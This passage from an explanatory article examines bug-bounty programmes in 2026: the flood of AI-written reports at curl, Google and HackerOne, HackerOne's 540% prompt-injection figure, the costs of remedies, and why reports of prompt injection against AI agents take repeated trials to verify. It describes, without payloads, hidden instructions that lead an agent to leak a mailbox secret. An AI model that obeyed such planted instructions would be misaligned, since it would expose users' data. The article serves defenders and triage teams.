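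Google already goes further with its Chrome browser and ChromeOS, eventually publishing all reported vulnerabilities regardless of the reward paid. It hopes other companies will adopt a similar policy for every report they reward. Such a policy would cover all three of Guan's reports, but if reports could be published only after a fix, GitHub could keep the one it received private as long as it regarded the exposure as a limitation of its design.

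## Report volume, and how programmes cope with reports written by AI

Google's plan to publish rewarded reports is partly a response to AI. Google receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, because researchers use AI agents to find flaws and write them up. These figures cover its bounty programme for all kinds of software. Few published figures on report volume concern AI products alone.

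Reports now take little effort to write, but someone still has to check whether they are true. Elastic, a search software company, says its analysts spend most of their time on reports they close as "informative" or "not applicable".

### The cost of one valid report

Suppose a hypothetical programme receives 1,000 reports a month and its staff spend 30 minutes checking each one, or 500 hours in total. If 5% of the reports are valid, the staff find 50 real flaws and spend 10 hours for each. If 15% are valid, they find 150 and spend about 3.3 hours for each.

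When a larger share of reports is valid, the team spends less time finding each real flaw, but its total work doesn't fall. If volume doubles and 15% of reports are still valid, the team needs 1,000 hours a month, or more than six people working full time. It also has 300 flaws to repair.

### Poor reports, then too many good ones

Curl, an open-source project whose software transfers data over the internet, has had both problems. It is not an AI product, but its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually detailed figures. The project's bounty began in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that more than 15% of reports used to be real, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. He ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to send invented flaws.

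The quality then recovered. In April, Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that 15% to 16% of reports were again real vulnerabilities and that almost all reporters were using AI, judging by how they wrote. By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024 (Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*). The table combines his figures, with the number of reports in 2024 set at 100:

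| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | About 15 | About 85 |
| 2025 | About 200 | Fewer than 10 | More than 190 |
| Spring 2026, at an annual rate | 400 to 500 | About 60 to 80 | About 340 to 425 |

By this estimate, curl's team was dealing with more unconfirmed reports in spring 2026 than when poor reports led it to close the bounty. More of these reports now described ordinary bugs, so they wasted less of the team's time. But Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports, and his wife had told him she was worried about his hours.

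It is unclear how much ending curl's bounty helped. The project moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, then moved it back a month later. More capable AI models also appeared in February. Report volume fell for a few weeks and then passed its earlier level, even though curl still paid nothing. Money can't fully explain the poor reports of 2025 either, because HackerOne told Stenberg that volume at other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or declined slightly that year.

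Other evidence shows that AI can find real flaws. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* describes how an AI tool from the security company XBOW reported 285 vulnerabilities and reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. In a five-month review for HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), 49% of reports from autonomous tools were valid. These tools did best at finding simple, repetitive web flaws, so the figure may not apply to complicated attacks.

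### Volume at Google and on the bounty platforms

Google's bug-bounty programme for its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go, had a worse experience than curl in 2026. In March, CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that the programme would require stronger proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source code automatically. On 1 October, the programme stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid".

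Google has suspended only part of its open-source bug bounty. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that the programme still accepts supply-chain reports, and that flaws closely linked to Google's AI products belong in the company's separate AI programme. Anyone who finds an injection in Gemini can therefore still report it there. Google promises an update on the open-source programme in early 2027.

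Google's programme offered up to $31,337 while curl offered nothing, which fits the theory that money attracts careless reports. But the two also differ in their software, rules and reviewers, and Google has not published how many reports it received or what share were valid.

HackerOne hosts programmes for many companies, so its figures are broader. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that volume across all software rose 22% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and was 130% higher than a year earlier. HackerOne had already counted reports from autonomous tools in 2025, so Lee's description of January 2026 as part of a "human-only submission era" that ended in February can't be literally true. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that researchers in the company's WordPress bounty said they had used AI for 16% of reports in late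 November 2025 and about 66% by spring.

In spring 2026, HackerOne said that about 25% of findings were confirmed as exploitable and that this rate had held steady while submissions grew 76% in a year. That is hard to reconcile with its annual totals, which show valid reports rising only 9%, from about 84,900 in the year to June 2025 to 92,194 in the following year. Even if submissions had been 76% above the previous year's level in only the last five months of that year, a constant valid share would have increased valid reports by about 32%. Some reports may still have been waiting for a decision, or HackerOne may define "valid" and "exploitable" differently.

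Companies are also falling behind on fixes. According to HackerOne (2026), the number of valid reports without a fix rose 131% between 2024 and 2026, even though companies were resolving critical flaws 61% faster. Better triage alone would send more work to engineers who are already overloaded.

### What rose by 540%

HackerOne's best-known figure, a 540% surge in prompt injection vulnerabilities, does concern AI products. The company announced it in October 2025 and called these vulnerabilities the fastest-growing threat in AI security (HackerOne, 2025). The underlying chart compares valid reports in OWASP's prompt injection category in the year to June 2025 with those from the year before. The figure therefore counts flaws that researchers found and programmes accepted, not attacks by criminals.

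A 540% increase means 6.4 times as many reports, but HackerOne did not give the number for either year. The rise could have been from 10 reports to 64, or from 1,000 to 6,400.

The number of programmes that covered AI or received a valid AI report rose 270% in a year, to 1,121. Adjusted for that rise, the number of prompt injection reports per programme grew by about 70%. This is still substantial, but much of the overall increase in these reports probably reflects companies opening their AI products to testing.

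HackerOne (2026) repeated the 540% figure on 18 March, nine months after the data ended, in a press release launching a paid service that tests for prompt injection. The headline applies the figure to "AI vulnerabilities" in general, but the increase for all AI flaws was 210%.

Growth may since have slowed sharply. HackerOne's 2026 figures show valid AI reports up 222% over two years. If the company counted reports the same way as before, they rose only about 4% in the second year. But the 2026 figures include categories missing from the earlier chart, such as system prompt leakage, so the method may have changed.

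### Remedies and what they lose

Programmes have tried many ways to reduce the load. Most of them also keep out some people with real findings.

| Remedy | Example | Whom it deters | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger proof | Google's open-source programme | People who send a model's output without testing it | Real flaws that are hard to reproduce |
| Minimum reputation | Node.js | People with new accounts | Skilled newcomers |
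| Identity checks | HackerOne | People who return under another name after a ban | Researchers who need anonymity |
| Automatic closing | HackerOne, HackenProof | Few people, because it mainly saves staff time | Real flaws that the software misjudges |
| Limits on intake | Public programmes on HackerOne | Anyone who arrives after the limit is reached | Serious flaws that someone finds late |
| A fee for each report | Firedancer | People who send many weak reports | Researchers who can't risk the money |
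| Higher rewards for better reports | OpenAI's bonuses | Nobody, but careful work pays more | Money, if reviewers reward polish over substance |
| Suspension | curl, Google | Everyone | All findings during the pause |

The software project Node.js received over 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, more than its team could handle. It began requiring a minimum HackerOne Signal score, which reflects the quality of a person's earlier reports. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) adds that since 19 February people without a score have had to contact the team through Slack. Newcomers can therefore still reach the team, but this takes more effort on both sides.

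HackerOne made identity checks compulsory for its bounty programmes in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's programme runs on HackerOne, so the requirement presumably applies to people who report flaws in Claude Code. Identity checks make it harder to evade a ban, but they don't prevent a verified user from submitting large numbers of untested reports.

Automatic closing affects the workload most. HackerOne's AI agents process close to half of all reports and close clear cases such as duplicates and spam. A person reviews the decision if the researcher comments on it. HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency software, triages 70% of its reports without a person (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*).

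Lee says the agents are at least as accurate as HackerOne's human analysts on these simple cases, but does not give an error rate. Even a 1% error rate could matter. If software closed 500 of the 1,000 reports in the illustrative programme and was wrong about 1% of those, it would reject five of the 50 real flaws. Agent flaws may be especially easy to misjudge, because two injections with similar text can exploit different missing checks.

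Firedancer, a project that develops software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, charges for reports. Since October 2026, researchers who want a bounty have had to destroy one SOL, the network's currency, for each report, and they do not get it back even if the report is a duplicate. A fee makes careless reporting less profitable. If the fee were $100 and the reward $2,000, a report would be financially worth sending only if it had more than a 5% chance of earning the reward. Stenberg rejected a fee for curl because international payments and refunds would create work, and because it would exclude some people with legitimate findings. Firedancer's approach avoids the work of refunds but still excludes some of these people.

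Specialists disagree about rewards. In Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*, Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, argues that programmes should pay less now that AI has made flaws easier to find. Katie Moussouris, who pioneered bug bounties at Microsoft, says that any payment can be enough incentive to use cheap AI labour. If she is right, a modest cut would deter few careless reporters.

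Cutting bounties could also drive away the best researchers. HackerOne examined 68 cases where a programme cut its bounties by at least 20%, and compared the 12 weeks before and after. Valid reports fell by 22% on average and critical ones by half. HackerOne benefits when customers run attractive programmes. It also describes no comparison group, so other changes could explain part of the decline. Its cases date from 2018 to 2025, before the surge of 2026. Paying more for careful reports, as OpenAI does, avoids this risk but doesn't stop anyone from sending poor ones.

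The curl project tried the simplest remedy and accepted no reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026. Stenberg announced the break in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) and afterwards called it "possibly our best project decision in a long while" in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). Attackers could still exploit vulnerabilities during the break, but the risk was fairly low for curl, whose recent vulnerabilities have all been of low or medium severity. A similar pause would be harder to justify for an agent that reads customers' mail.

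### Checking a report about an agent

Reviewers can often reject a false report about conventional software by reading the code. In December 2023, somebody sent curl a well-written report of a memory error. Stenberg read the relevant code three times within 19 minutes and found no error. He closed the report that afternoon, after the reporter answered his questions with more invented details.

A reviewer can't tell from the code whether a language model will follow a hidden instruction. The reviewer has to run the attack, and a few failures don't prove that the report is false. To be 99% sure of seeing at least one success, a reviewer needs seven independent trials if the attack works half the time, and 44 if it works 10% of the time. At five minutes per trial, that would take 35 minutes and 3 hours 40 minutes respectively.

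False reports therefore take the longest to check. A reviewer who only wants to know whether an attack is possible can stop at the first success, which takes two trials on average if the attack works half the time. If the report is invented, the reviewer has to complete the whole series. Adding seven five-minute trials to each report in the illustrative programme would increase total review time from 500 hours to about 1,080. If 5% of reports are valid, reviewers would spend nearly 22 hours for each real flaw instead of 10.

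Each trial can also take more preparation than a test of ordinary software. The reviewer may need a fresh account with realistic mail, the same connectors the researcher used, and an empty memory, so that one attempt does not affect the next. Some attacks need several exchanges with the agent before they succeed or fail.

Automation could do most of this work if the result of an attack is easy to measure. XBOW's head, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, does not trust a language model's claim that a flaw exists, and attributes his tool's success to checking its findings with conventional software. A vendor could do the same by planting an invented secret in a test mailbox, running the reported attack many times, and recording whether the secret reaches an outside server. Staff would still have to build the mailbox and decide whether repeated failures mean the report was false or the model has changed since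 the researcher tested it.
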